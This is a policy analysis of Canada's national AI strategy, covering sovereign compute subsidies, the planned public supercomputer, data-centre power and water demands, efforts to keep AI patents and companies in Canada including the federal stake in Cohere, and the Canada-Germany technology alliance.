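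The government's definition of "sovereign" has become stricter. McIntyre (2026), in *Ottawa just gave its clearest definition yet of sovereign AI*, describes the rules that took effect in November for the AI Compute Access Fund, which subsidizes companies' computing bills. To get the highest rate, a company must use a provider that is incorporated in Canada, is owned and operated by Canadians, and makes its decisions and keeps its data in the country. In the fund's first phase, a foreign company's Canadian subsidiary could qualify for the same rate as a Canadian-owned provider.

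An ISED spokesperson told McIntyre that the definition applies only to this fund. The Canadian Shield Institute, a think tank, wants similar criteria for federal contracts in general. The criteria McIntyre lists cover location and ownership, but not whether the provider has enough American business to receive a CLOUD Act order.

### Build, partner or buy

The government calls its rule for choosing between Canadian and foreign technology "build-partner-buy". ISED's version in the strategy is flexible. Canada will build its key capabilities at home "whenever possible", and partner with allies or buy existing products "when appropriate". Carney's version, which he said follows the government's Defence Industrial Strategy, is a strict sequence that allows buying from abroad "only after exhausting all of these options".

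Under ISED's wording, a federal department that needs a cloud service next month could choose an American company because it was faster or cheaper. Carney's wording would require the department to establish first that no Canadian firm or allied partnership could do the job.

In practice, the government has followed the looser version. ISED expects the giant cloud companies, or "hyperscalers", to supply much of the AI computing power Canada needs, and it welcomes their investment where Canadians clearly benefit. The Compute Access Fund still pays up to half of what a company spends renting computing power from a foreign firm's Canadian subsidiary.

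### The earlier $2 billion

Much of the money for computing power is older than AI for All. The 2024 federal budget set aside up to $2 billion, which Government of Canada's *Canada to drive billions in investments to build domestic AI compute capacity* (2024) divides as follows:

- up to $1 billion for public computing infrastructure, mainly a supercomputer
- up to $700 million for the AI Compute Challenge, which supports new or larger commercial data centres
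- up to $300 million for the Compute Access Fund

In the new strategy, ISED promises to keep delivering on these commitments and adds $700 million to the Compute Access Fund. This money is separate from the AI Compute Challenge, which has the same budget but pays for building data centres. The strategy also lists the supercomputer as a key action, although the government had begun taking applications for it seven weeks earlier.

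### The public supercomputer

ISED promises a "world-leading" supercomputer by 2031 for researchers and smaller companies. The Government of Canada (2025) offered up to $705 million for it, and ISED's *Program guide* now offers about $890 million over seven fiscal years for design, construction and operation. The guide also warns of steep price increases for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, so the extra money may not buy a more powerful machine.

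Only universities, non-profits and groups led by one of them could apply. Bids closed on June 1, three days before Carney launched the strategy. Queen's University had agreed with Bell Canada to propose a site in Kingston, Ontario (Queen's University, *Laying the groundwork for Canada's AI and data sovereignty*, 2025). It later partnered with Simon Fraser University (Rideout, *Queen's and Simon Fraser University partner to strengthen Canada's supercomputing capabilities*, 2026). A Quebec bid was also likely, probably from Laval University, according to Research Money's *Canada ready to build its own world-class supercomputer*.

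The government does not appear to have named a winner. ISED wants the machine to offer significant service within 18 months of a signed agreement. If the parties sign in early 2027, it could start service in the second half of 2028, well before the 2031 deadline. But Parliament still has to approve the funds, and the builder has to get enough GPUs.

The supercomputer's sovereignty test is looser on ownership than the Compute Access Fund's but stricter on control. Canadian organizations may either own the core equipment or control it by contract. Applicants must limit the ways a foreign party could cut off access, and Canadian experts must be able to review changes to the software, including suppliers' proprietary code, so that an operator could look for hidden weaknesses in an update before installing it.

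A university team could use the supercomputer to train a cancer detection model on patient scans without renting an American cloud. It would not replace a hospital's cloud provider, because projects get allotted time on a research machine, which isn't built to keep a records system running continuously.

In the meantime, the government set aside up to $200 million for existing public systems. Recent federal upgrades include more than $40 million for Simon Fraser's existing supercomputer, Fir, and $21.8 million for Nibi at the University of Waterloo, according to Research Money. Canada also agreed in October to join a European supercomputer program, according to *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities* (McLauchlan, 2026).

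### The Compute Access Fund

The Compute Access Fund is further along than the other new commitments. It is open to Canadian companies with fewer than 500 employees that are developing AI products and have computing costs between $100,000 and $5 million. Companies must have a plan to sell the product and either revenue or a first large round of venture capital. The fund now covers up to 80 percent of eligible costs for computing from a Canadian-owned provider and 50 percent from others, according to *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs* (Riehl, 2026).

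The subsidy gives companies a strong reason to choose a Canadian-owned provider. A start-up with a $1 million bill would pay $500,000 itself if it used a foreign company's subsidiary, but only $200,000 if it used a Canadian-owned provider. The Canadian-owned provider could charge two and a half times as much and still cost the start-up no more. In the first phase, both kinds of provider could qualify for a 67 percent subsidy, so it gave companies no reason to prefer Canadian ownership.

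The higher rate also means the money buys less. The additional $700 million would support $875 million of computing at 80 percent, compared with $1.4 billion at 50 percent. If Canadian providers have little spare capacity, they can also raise prices in response to the subsidy, since their customers pay only a fifth of any increase.

By November 26, the government had committed $118 million to 89 companies, an average of about $1.3 million each. The total was less than half of the original $300 million, although Riehl reports that demand had far exceeded the full amount. The first call for proposals closed in July 2025, and 45 of the companies did not learn until 16 months later that they would get support. That is a long wait for a start-up, which may change its product and AI model several times in a year. The current call is open only to health and life sciences companies, which have until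 January 4, 2027, to apply, according to Telecompaper's *Canadian govt boosts investment in AI Compute Access Fund*.

### Large data centres

The strategy's largest promise of computing capacity is also its least certain. The industry measures a data centre's capacity by the electricity it can draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, or 1,000 MW). In June, ISED was finalizing partnerships to build data centres that could each grow to at least 100 MW. The partners had proposed a total of 850 MW by 2030, which could later increase to 2.3 GW with tens of billions of dollars in investment. ISED does not name the partners or the sites in its plans for the fourth pillar.

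Canada's commercial users will need an estimated 5.5 GW of AI compute by 2030, though ISED cautions that estimates of demand vary. The proposed 850 MW would cover about 15 percent of that, and the full 2.3 GW about 42 percent. ISED gives no date for the full 2.3 GW, and demand will probably have grown by the time it is built. Even if all the partnerships succeed, foreign-owned companies would probably supply most of Canada's AI computing in 2030.

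The 2026 budget added a promise to help Canadian AI companies access 500 MW of sovereign compute, about 9 percent of the same estimate. It is unclear whether the 850 MW includes this amount. Canada has only about 300 MW of AI data centre capacity today, according to a Boston Consulting Group report that BetaKit's Josh Scott cites, so either figure would be a large increase.

The government plans to reach the 500 MW by sharing developers' risk. A developer usually can't borrow the money for a data centre until customers have agreed to rent it for years, and lenders have more trust in a large foreign company's promise to pay than in a start-up's. This makes it harder for young Canadian firms to get computing capacity. "Almost nobody has capacity available at any price," Ali Asaria of the start-up Transformer Lab told BetaKit. Sean Mullin, a former economic adviser to the prime minister, called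 the situation a "chicken-and-egg" problem.

The budget mentions offtake agreements, in which a buyer commits in advance to purchase a data centre's output, and backstops, in which the government promises to cover some of the loss if the expected customers don't pay. Suppose 20 start-ups together reserve a 100 MW data centre and five of them fail. If demand is still strong, the operator rents their share to someone else and the backstop costs taxpayers nothing. If the market has collapsed, the government pays for unused servers, probably at several sites at once.

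Bell wants to build a 1.2 GW data centre in Saskatchewan, which would be the largest in Canada. The federal government is also looking to build a $1.5 billion data centre in the Ottawa area for its own operations, according to *Feds looking to build $1.5 billion data centre in Ottawa area* (Pringle, 2026).

| Project | Site | Operator | Cost | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public supercomputer | None reported | A university or non-profit | About $890 million in federal money | Bids closed in June, no winner reported |
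| Compute Access Fund | Any qualifying provider's | Cloud companies | $1 billion in federal money | $118 million committed, health call open |
| Partnership data centres (850 MW) | Not named in the strategy | Not named in the strategy | Tens of billions to reach 2.3 GW | Talks near completion in June |
| Sovereign compute for AI companies (500 MW) | Possibly several | Private developers | Depends on the guarantees | Promised in November, details still in development |
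| Federal government data centre | Ottawa area | Not reported | $1.5 billion | Advance notice in October |
| Bell data centre (1.2 GW) | Saskatchewan | Bell | Part of a $50 billion buildout | Planned |

### Imported chips

All these projects depend on foreign chips. ISED acknowledges that factories outside Canada make almost all GPUs. Under a "sovereign" AI deal that Bell, Cohere, Hypertec and Buzz HPC announced in June, Hypertec was to build the hardware in Canada, but for Nvidia's AI platform, according to Telecompaper's *Bell, Cohere, Hypertec, Buzz HPC partner to boost sovereign AI*.

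ISED promises to strengthen Canadian chip design and fabrication, partly by spinning off a federal photonics centre. Photonic chips use light to move data and can speed up the connections inside a data centre, but they do not replace GPUs. A GPU designed in Canada would probably still have to be made in a foreign factory.

Importing chips still leaves Canada less exposed than renting a foreign cloud. A foreign government can order a cloud company to stop serving Canadian customers immediately. If it bans chip exports, the GPUs already in Kingston or Saskatchewan keep working, though the owner may lose updates and spare parts and can't expand. Canada would have a few years to find another supplier before the equipment became outdated.

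### Electricity, water and local opposition

Electricity may limit the plan sooner than chips do. ISED says Canada's grid is one of the cleanest in the world but has little power available for large AI projects today. A 100 MW data centre running at full capacity uses about as much electricity in a year as 80,000 homes. Excluding cooling, 5.5 GW of AI compute running constantly would use about 48 terawatt-hours a year, or roughly 8 percent of the electricity Canada now generates.

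The government says Canada will need to double its electricity infrastructure by 2050, 20 years after the new data centres are due. In August it committed $10 billion to a $70 billion hydroelectric plan in Labrador that would add 14,000 MW, according to Digital Journal's *Canada puts $10B behind landmark $70B electricity build* (2026). That capacity is more than twice what the data centres would need, but large dams take many years to build, and homes, factories and electric vehicles will also need the power.

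Provinces and their utilities also decide which large customers to connect. Since 2023, Quebec has required the energy minister's approval for new connections of 5 MW or more, so Ottawa alone could not promise power to a large data centre there.

A data centre's emissions also depend on where it is built. ISED points out that more than 83 percent of the country's electricity comes from renewable and other low-emission sources, but Saskatchewan, where Bell plans its giant site, still relies mainly on gas and coal. A data centre there would have much higher emissions than the national average suggests, unless it had its own clean supply.

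A data centre's water use depends on its cooling system. Some systems evaporate water to remove heat, while others circulate the same liquid in a closed loop, which saves water but can take more electricity. Canada's cold climate helps reduce both water and electricity use because operators can cool servers with outside air for much of the year. It helps least during summer heat waves, when rivers may be low and households are running air conditioners. In its discussion of data centres, ISED promises "robust environmental standards" but sets no limit on water use.

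ISED also promises "tangible benefits for local communities", but these are hard to deliver because a data centre employs many people during construction and few afterwards. A town may reasonably prefer to save its power for a factory with more permanent jobs. In January 2025, Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation wrote to Alberta's premier to object to Wonder Valley, a huge data centre proposed near Grande Prairie, citing the effect on its water and a lack of consultation. Carney has promised to build "in full partnership with Indigenous peoples". If the government approaches communities only after it has chosen a site and a partner, those communities will have little left to negotiate.

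### Resilience and other uses of the money

Public money might do more good elsewhere. Private companies are already investing heavily in Canadian data centres, so subsidies may pay for some capacity that companies would have built anyway. GPUs also lose value quickly. A supercomputer that opens in 2028 could be well behind the best machines when its federal funding ends in 2033, and the government would have to pay again to replace it. By contrast, a researcher who stays in Canada can train students for decades. The strategy's nearly $350 million for the national AI institutes and their researchers is less than half the supercomputer's budget.

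More computing power would also do little for the many businesses that consider AI irrelevant to their work.

The spending can be defended as insurance, which can be worth buying even if nobody ever makes a claim. In *Sovereign AI*, Sandle (2026) argues that AI's future will increasingly depend on who owns the machines that run it. If three American companies hold most of the cloud market, a single decision in Washington could disrupt hospitals, banks and government offices on the same day. Canada could not build replacements during the crisis, because data centres take years to finish.

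Canadian-controlled computing power would not protect against every loss of access to AI. When Anthropic's models were suspended in June, Canadian data centres would not have restored access, because the company controls the models as well as the servers they run on. Canadians would have needed a different model to run on their own machines, either from Cohere or from a developer that lets anyone download its models. Sovereign compute is therefore worth much more if such models are available.

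Canadian-controlled computing power would also be scarce. In a complete cut-off, 850 MW would meet about 15 percent of estimated commercial demand, so someone would have to decide whether hospitals, payment systems or AI companies came first. ISED doesn't set that order in its plans for the fourth pillar. A hospital also couldn't switch providers overnight, because software built for one company's cloud often needs months of work before it runs on another. It would need a tested backup with a second provider. Helping hospitals and utilities pay for such backups might buy more resilience per dollar than another large data centre.

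Public spending is easiest to justify for sensitive government systems, critical services and research that would otherwise depend on foreign clouds. Paying 80 percent of a start-up's computing bill is harder to justify if its product handles no sensitive data and could move to another provider in a week. ISED could reserve the highest rate for companies that work with health records or other sensitive information. The current health and life sciences call comes close to this, and ISED could keep a similar condition if it opens the fund to other sectors.

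## Keeping intellectual property and profits in Canada

Sovereign data centres would keep Canadians' data under Canadian law, but much of the money from AI could still go abroad if foreign companies own the software that runs in them. The government tries to keep more of the industry's patents, companies and profits in the country through the fifth pillar of AI for All. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada calls it an "uncomfortable reality" that so many promising Canadian companies grow elsewhere. Most of the pillar's measures help people start and expand AI companies but don't affect who can buy them later. Direct federal ownership goes further, but the government's largest stake, in the Toronto company Cohere, is probably only about 4 percent.

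### How value leaves Canada

Patents usually go to whoever employs the inventor. If a Montréal professor spends two days a week at an American company's research lab, her contract will normally give the company ownership of what she invents there. The company can then charge Canadian firms to use the invention, or refuse to let them.

Some founders incorporate in the United States from the start, often in Delaware because American investors know Delaware company law. Others move later or sell to a foreign buyer. In *Why Canada invested in Cohere*, Soltys (2026) cites Taalas and Tenstorrent, two AI chip companies that began in Toronto, as examples of firms Canada has lost in these ways. Evan Solomon told Soltys it was his job as AI minister to give such companies reasons to stay.

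Takeovers are common because investors eventually want their money back, and few young Canadian companies list on a stock exchange. According to CVCA, the Canadian venture capital association, investors sold their stakes in 40 companies in 2024 for a total of $5.17 billion, mainly through acquisitions. No venture-backed company went public that year. One foreign takeover, AstraZeneca's $3.26 billion purchase of the cancer drug developer Fusion Pharmaceuticals, made up 63 percent of the total.

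Foreign investors also earn a share of the profits from companies that stay in Canada. American investors supplied 53 percent of the venture capital invested in Canada in 2024, according to Newswire.ca. Among 35 of the largest growth financings between 2021 and 2024, Americans led 20 and Canadians led 10 (CVCA, 2026). Lead investors can gain influence over a company's board and any later sale. If an American fund pays $20 million for a fifth of a company that later sells for $500 million, the fund collects $100 million, but without its investment the company might not have existed to be sold.

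Individual payments for foreign software are smaller, but they recur. A law firm that subscribes to an American AI assistant sends most of the fee abroad every month. The government wants 60 percent of businesses to use AI by 2034. If it meets that target and most of those businesses buy American products, Canada could become more productive but also send more money abroad than it does now.

### A Toronto invention that Google owns

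One well-documented case began at the University of Toronto, where Geoffrey Hinton and his students published a method called dropout in 2012. It helps a neural network, the kind of software behind modern AI, perform better on examples it hasn't seen. The method switches off a random set of the network's artificial neurons at each step of training, so the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. The researchers acknowledged federal and Ontario funding in a longer 2014 paper.

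Hinton and two of the students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, then formed DNNresearch, the start-up that Google bought in March 2013. It had no products. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Google won an auction for it with a bid of 44 million US dollars. In 2016 the United States granted Google a patent on dropout, with Hinton and his colleagues as the inventors.

Canadian taxpayers had helped pay for an invention that an American company came to own. The patent may not have harmed Canada much, because dropout became a standard technique and Google does not appear to have stopped anyone from using it. Google gained more by hiring the three researchers, which patent rules would not have prevented.

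Some of the value also came back to Canada. Hinton kept a post at the University of Toronto, and Google later opened an AI lab in the city. Two of Cohere's three founders, Aidan Gomez and Nick Frosst, worked in Google's AI research group before starting the company. All three founders had studied computer science at the university, according to its article *AI company Cohere, founded by U of T alumni*.

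There is little data on who owns the patents from Canadian AI research as a whole, and ISED gives none in the fifth pillar. In the best-known estimate, the patent lawyer Jim Hinton found that foreign companies owned about three-quarters of the patents linked to Mila and the Vector Institute. Some of the institutes' researchers also held jobs at companies such as Nvidia and Uber, which paid for the work in their own labs, so the estimate doesn't mean that foreign companies took three-quarters of what Canadian taxpayers had paid for. A more useful count would sort the patents by who funded the research.

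### Do 70 percent of startups leave?

In the strategy, ISED writes, without giving a source, that "nearly 70 percent of Canadian-led startups" end up with headquarters outside the country. The claim appears in a passage about the Venture Scientist Fund, a US$100 million fund that Mila and the investment firm Inovia Capital launched in January 2026 to turn university research into companies. In its own report, Mila put the share at two-thirds in 2024, but counted only "high-potential" startups that had raised more than $1 million.

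Both figures probably come from Leaders Fund, a venture capital firm that studied 2,932 Canadian-led companies. According to Better Dwelling's *Canadians Leaving To Create Startups Abroad*, each had raised at least US$1 million between 2015 and 2024, and the data came from Specter, a commercial startup database. Leaders Fund found that 32.4 percent of the companies were in Canada in 2024, which leaves 67.6 percent abroad. Nearly half were in the United States.

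ISED dropped the condition about money, so its version seems to cover every startup that a Canadian runs. Its phrase "ending up" suggests that the companies moved, but some may never have been in Canada, such as one that a Canadian graduate of Stanford started in California. The study covers all kinds of startups, not only those in AI.

The Logic reports that 70.3 percent of the companies founded from 2015 to 2019 were in Canada, while The Deep Dive's *Only A Third Of Canadian-Led Startups Stay In Canada* (2025) gives the earlier share as more than 67 percent. On either figure, the share in Canada has since fallen by more than half, which is more worrying than the latest share alone.

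Part of that drop may come from the method. The 2024 figure appears to cover companies founded that year, which had only months to raise their first million. Leaders Fund also found that Canadian-led companies in the United States raised more than those in Canada, so they would tend to reach the threshold sooner. A count this early would miss many slower companies in Canada. Leaders Fund could test this by counting the 2024 companies again in a few years. The drop is so large that some of it is probably real, but the evidence doesn't support the government's claim about Canadian-led startups in general.

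### The Canadian Tech Growth Fund

The government has four main remedies, which affect ownership in different ways.

| Remedy | Federal money | Effect on ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Tech Growth Fund | $500 million | The government may own part of some companies |
| Commercialization at the national AI institutes | $130 million | More new companies, which foreigners can still buy |
| Elevate IP and IP Assist | $159 million from the 2025 budget | Small companies hold more patents, which they can still sell |
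| Buy Canadian and anchor purchasing | No separate sum | Companies with more revenue may need to sell fewer shares |

The Tech Growth Fund is for AI companies that have outgrown their first investors and need much larger sums to expand. It would offer "flexible growth capital" and let the government take shares "at times", according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI strategy looks to shift government from startup supporter to stakeholder*. ISED argues that Canadians would then share in the companies' profits, and points to similar policies in France, Japan and the United States.

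The $500 million fund is small compared with the market. Investors put $3.1 billion of venture capital into Canadian AI companies in 2025, according to ISED, which ranks Canada fifth in the world. The fund equals 16 percent of that total. If the government spends it evenly over five years, it would add $100 million a year, or about 3 percent of the 2025 total. It could still matter a great deal to individual companies, since it is enough for 20 investments of $25 million each.

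It would also be less new than it sounds, because the federally owned Business Development Bank of Canada had already committed $500 million to one fund for later-stage technology companies and $450 million to another program, according to BetaKit's *BDC Capital targets late-stage tech companies*. For bigger deals, the government plans to use its new sovereign wealth fund, the $25 billion Canada Strong Fund, according to The Deep Dive's *Carney Government’s National AI Strategy to Launch Startup Fund*.

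A small stake gives the government a share of the profits but little control. Suppose it owns 5 percent of a robotics company and an American competitor offers $400 million to buy the company. The government would receive $20 million, but it could not normally stop the sale as a shareholder. It would need a special right to do that, such as a veto over selling the patents abroad, and ISED does not mention one in its plans for the fund. The government can already block some foreign takeovers under the Investment Canada Act, mainly on national security grounds, whether or not it owns shares.

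The fund could do more to keep companies in Canada by offering money early enough that founders don't have to seek it in California. Many technology leaders welcomed the new funding, but several told The Logic that its success could depend on how much Ottawa lets private investors decide where it goes. Private investors lose their own money on a bad choice, while a minister may be tempted to rescue a failing company in an important riding.

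By the 2026 budget, the Department of Finance was also supposed to explore ways to encourage Canadians to reinvest gains from successful technology companies in new AI startups. Canadians could then own more of these startups from the beginning, for example if a founder who has just sold her company invests $2 million in four new ones.

### Research, patents and federal contracts

The $130 million for the national AI institutes would pay for commercialization programs, including one for "Founders-in-Residence". A researcher who has built a good medical imaging model, for example, often doesn't know how to find a first customer, and an experienced founder could help her. These programs would likely lead to more companies, but ISED does not say in the strategy whether those companies would have to stay in Canada or keep their patents there.

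Elevate IP and IP Assist help small companies decide what to patent, what to keep secret and how to license what they own. This advice can prevent expensive mistakes. For example, a start-up that lets a large customer write the contract may later find that the customer owns any improvements to the start-up's software. But a company that owns its patents outright is more attractive to foreign buyers, so the programs may raise the price of a takeover without making one less likely.

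Federal purchasing could do more for Canadian ownership than the size of these programs suggests. The government can act as an anchor customer, a large early buyer whose orders help a young company grow. Suppose a start-up worth $20 million before new investment needs $5 million to expand. It could sell new shares amounting to a fifth of the company, or win a federal contract that leaves it with $5 million after costs. The contract would let the founders keep their full stake and show foreign customers that a national government trusts the product.

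The Buy Canadian policy is meant to steer federal contracts to domestic suppliers, but it began in December 2025 with contracts of at least $25 million, which few young AI companies can bid on. To help them, a department would have to split its purchases into smaller contracts and decide quickly, and slow purchasing was one of the task force's main complaints.

The policy's effect on ownership also depends on which companies count as Canadian. If a local office and staff are enough, an American company's subsidiary could win a contract and send the profits to the United States. The stricter definition the government uses for its computing subsidies doesn't apply to these contracts.

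### Who owns Cohere

Cohere is the government's main test of the fifth pillar. It sells language models to businesses and governments, which can run them on their own computers and so keep control of sensitive data. *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI* (Trinh, 2026) reports that the company has 300 customers, 20 times as many as a year earlier. They include the Royal Bank of Canada, the Japanese technology company Fujitsu and the German submarine maker TKMS. Every foreign customer brings money into Canada, which partly offsets what Canadian businesses pay for American AI.

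In April 2026 Cohere announced a deal with Aleph Alpha, a German AI company. The two firms called it a merger, but a source told BetaKit that Cohere, the larger company, was buying Aleph Alpha. Takeovers can therefore bring technology into Canadian companies as well as take it out of them.

The terms became somewhat less Canadian over the summer. In April, the plan was for a global headquarters in Toronto and a European one in Germany, according to BetaKit's *Cohere to acquire Germany’s Aleph Alpha in sovereign AI play*. Riehl (2026) reported in *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* that by September, when the companies signed the agreement, Cohere planned headquarters in both Toronto and Berlin. Aleph Alpha's leaders were to become Cohere's chief operating officer and chief research officer. The deal still needed regulatory approval in September, but it had apparently closed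 by early November.

On October 29 Carney announced that the government would invest up to $1.6 billion in Cohere. The money is part of a private financing round targeting $7 billion and valuing the company at $35.7 billion. Schwarz Group, a German retail company that had invested in Aleph Alpha, led the round. According to Telecompaper's *Cohere raises CAD 7 bln from Canadian govt, Schwarz, BCE*, the other investors include Nvidia, Bell Ventures and Prosperity7 Ventures, the venture arm of the Saudi oil company Aramco. Inovia Capital, whose partner Patrick Pichette had urged the government to support Cohere, also took part.

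| Test of being Canadian | Cohere in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Founders | Three former University of Toronto students |
| Legal home | Canada, with a promise to stay |
| Headquarters | Toronto and Berlin |
| Investors | More than 60, from several countries |
| Leader of the latest round | Schwarz Group of Germany |
| Patents and models | No published promise to keep them in Canada |

When the merger was announced, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to merge in sovereign AI push* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported that Cohere would remain Canadian-owned. Outsiders can't easily check whether that is still true, because the main reports on the October funding round don't include each investor's share. In its September announcement, Cohere (2026) referred to "unique governance safeguards" for digital sovereignty. These could include special voting rights that keep control in Canada or Germany even if investors elsewhere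 hold most of the shares.

Cohere was still a private company at the time of the October round. If it later lists its shares in New York, anyone will be able to buy them. Most of its profits could then go to shareholders abroad, even if it kept its Canadian incorporation, its Toronto office and most of its engineers.

### What the government gets for $1.6 billion

The government has not disclosed how much of Cohere it will own. Dividing $1.6 billion by the valuation gives about 4.5 percent. If the valuation doesn't include the $7 billion of new money, the share would be closer to 3.7 percent. Both estimates assume the government pays the full amount and the same price per share as other investors.

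In return, Cohere made several commitments, listed in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026). By 2030 it will create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada and commit at least $1.7 billion to computing infrastructure there. It will also remain incorporated in Canada, keep a Canadian headquarters and continue to work with the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The government will invest in stages and receive regular reports on the company's progress.

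Paying in stages gives the government some leverage until the last payment, since it can presumably hold back money if Cohere falls short. The promise of a Canadian headquarters allows for a second one in Berlin, and the published list doesn't cover what happens if someone buys the company.

Leslyn Lewis, the Conservative critic for AI, asked what guarantees would keep Cohere's technology in Canada and what would happen after a sale or a broken commitment, according to McIntyre (2026), in *Conservatives challenge Ottawa to justify its $1.6B Cohere investment*. Her colleague Adam Chambers asked why a company with so many private investors needed public money. Canada Development Investment Corporation, the federal company that negotiated the deal, declined to disclose the terms the government had agreed to.

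Chambers has a point about the money, since private investors were ready to supply most of the round and Cohere would probably have grown without federal money. The better argument for the investment is that it bought commitments on jobs and computing that private investors had no reason to demand. The public can't judge whether those commitments were worth the price until the government publishes how it will enforce them.

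The stake also concentrates a lot of money in one company. It is more than three times the size of the Tech Growth Fund and probably the largest federal equity investment ever in a single private technology company, according to *Why Canada's Cohere stake has struck a nerve* (Scott, 2026). The government seems comfortable with that. Finance Minister François-Philippe Champagne expects the state to play a larger role in creating national champions, according to *Finance Minister calls Cohere the "poster child" for government investment* (Nichols, 2026), and Solomon has said Cohere won't be the last.

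Before it bought shares in Cohere, Ottawa promised up to $240 million toward the company's computing in December 2024 and signed an agreement in August 2025 to look for uses of Cohere's AI in the public service. That agreement was not a purchase order, and it is unclear how much the government now spends on Cohere's products.

Lucy Hargreaves of Build Canada objected that Ottawa was becoming "the owner, the funder, the customer and the regulator" of the same companies, as Soltys reports. These roles can easily conflict. If the Canadian AI Safety Institute found a serious flaw in a Cohere model just before the company went public, publishing the finding would reduce the value of the government's shares. A department choosing between Cohere and a cheaper Canadian rival would face a similar conflict. Independent evaluators and open bidding would help with both problems.

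### Conditions on public research money

Some critics want the government to act earlier, when it funds the research. Jim Balsillie, a former head of the company that made the BlackBerry, has argued for years that Canada pays for inventions and then lets foreign companies profit from them. The government could require universities to offer their inventions to Canadian companies first, or start-ups to repay their grants if a buyer moves the technology abroad.

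Opponents fear that such rules would drive investors away. If an American company would pay $200 million for a start-up and the best Canadian bidder only $120 million, a ban on selling to foreign buyers would cost the shareholders $80 million. Investors would anticipate this loss and pay less for their shares from the start. Some founders might refuse the grant and incorporate in Delaware, although the rule is meant to keep companies in Canada.

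Companies that accept research grants from Israel generally need permission to transfer the resulting technology abroad, and usually have to repay a multiple of the grant if they do. Israel still has one of the world's most active start-up industries, so these conditions don't necessarily deter investors, although the country's close ties to American investors may make them more tolerant of such conditions there than elsewhere.

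A similar rule would suit the $130 million for Canada's AI institutes. A start-up that had received $500,000 could accept a foreign offer of $50 million and repay three times its grant. The repayment would be too small to prevent the sale, and the institute could use the $1.5 million to help another company. The rule would not stop researchers from taking jobs abroad, as Sutskever did when he moved to Google in California. To keep people like him, Canada has to compete on salaries, colleagues and computing power.

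## Alliances with other countries

Canada can't match American salaries or computing budgets on its own, and neither can most countries of its size. In the sixth pillar of AI for All, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada proposes that such countries combine their resources. Canada began with Germany. By November 2026 the partnership had produced joint funding for LawZero, but apparently no third member had joined. Canada has also signed AI agreements with about a dozen other partners, most of them much less specific than the one with Germany.

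### Why middle-sized countries would pool resources

ISED calls AI "a game of scale" that great powers and giant cloud companies dominate. Scale matters because many of the largest costs are fixed. Training a large language model costs about the same whether 40 million or 120 million people use it, so Canada and Germany would each pay less for a shared model than for one of their own. Safety institutes can save money by dividing up tests, with one checking models for hacking skills and another for knowledge of biological weapons. Joint purchasing would also give a young company in Toronto or Berlin more government customers.

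Canada and its partners need compatible rules for their alliances to work. The European Union's AI Act classes software that ranks job applicants as high-risk, while Canada has no equivalent law. A Canadian developer selling this software in Germany must therefore meet requirements that don't apply at home. Common technical standards would reduce but not remove the extra work.

Governments also have to buy from each other's companies, which is harder because each wants its own national champion. ISED expects the alliance to "open procurement opportunities for domestic champions", but Canada's Buy Canadian policy favours domestic suppliers, and a similar German policy could shut out Canadian companies. Cohere's merger with Aleph Alpha partly avoids the problem because the combined company can present itself as local in both countries.

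Each partner in an alliance has to accept some dependence on the others. If Canadian departments rented servers near Frankfurt, they would need a guarantee that Germany would not cut them off when its own companies ran short of computing power. An alliance would also need more than two countries, because the Canadian and German economies together are only about a quarter the size of the American one.

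### The Sovereign Technology Alliance

On December 8, 2025, Evan Solomon and his German counterpart, Karsten Wildberger, agreed in Montréal on a Canada-Germany Digital Alliance. The Government of Canada's *Joint statement by Canada’s Minister Solomon and Germany’s Minister Wildberger* (2025) lists AI, digital infrastructure, quantum technology and start-ups among its subjects. Officials were to write a workplan and finish a declaration on AI within months. The two countries also planned a joint call for quantum research proposals, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany deepen their collaboration on advanced technologies* (2025).

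The ministers signed the AI declaration in Munich on February 14, 2026, and launched the Sovereign Technology Alliance the same day. The declaration covers computing infrastructure, research, commercialization and talent. According to heise online's *Bridging the Atlantic*, the two countries also plan to invest jointly in expanding data centres and to cooperate on defence and semiconductors. The declaration is a statement of intent, so neither country has to build or pay for anything. The Government of Canada named no budget when it announced the signing.

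Some money and projects followed:

- **June 2026:** The two governments agreed to cooperate on chip supply, as described in the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany strengthen industrial partnership to build resilient semiconductor supply chains* (2026).
- **September 2026:** They promised LawZero up to $300 million.
- **Autumn 2026:** Both governments took a stake in Cohere. Canada is investing up to $1.6 billion, while Germany is paying a symbolic one euro in return for special rights, according to the German news report *Deutsch-kanadische Kooperation*.

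LawZero is the clearest result of the alliance, because the February declaration had already named its work as a possible area for cooperation. The Cohere merger is weaker evidence, since two private companies negotiated it and might have done so without an alliance. Germany's special rights could still prove important if they include a say over a future sale of the company. Germany would then have obtained for one euro a protection that Canada has not listed among the terms of its much larger investment.

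The strategy describes a more ambitious alliance, whose members would use common AI models, share digital infrastructure and agree on how to evaluate AI systems. Canada also promises to expand the alliance. On a visit to Berlin in November, Solomon spoke at a session called "Building a Sovereign Technology Alliance" and met ministers from France and the Netherlands, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada’s international AI partnerships* (2026). Neither country appears to have joined. Norway may be the closest to joining. Its digital minister met Solomon five days after the Munich launch, and their governments then published the *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026), but that is a separate agreement between the two countries.

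### Open-source AI

Countries can also share AI without a formal alliance by using open-source models, which developers publish for others to run and modify. A hospital can download such a model, run it on its own servers, adapt it to French-language records and keep using it even if the developer goes bankrupt or a foreign government bans exports. It can't do these things with a model it reaches only through an American company's website.

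ISED promises that Canada will lead an international effort to fund and maintain open-source AI in the public interest, and will help researchers, small companies and non-profits adopt it through an inventory and a shared library of tools. The key actions include no budget or start date for either promise.

The library would be the easier of the two to deliver, but someone would have to decide what belongs in it. DeepSeek is one of the Chinese and American systems that Canada and Germany want to depend on less, but anyone can download its models. Running one in Canada keeps a user's data out of China, but the developer may still have trained the model to avoid certain political subjects. Publishing a model also carries a safety risk, because users can remove its safeguards and the developer can't recall the copies. The library would be more useful if the Canadian AI Safety Institute tested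 the models in it.

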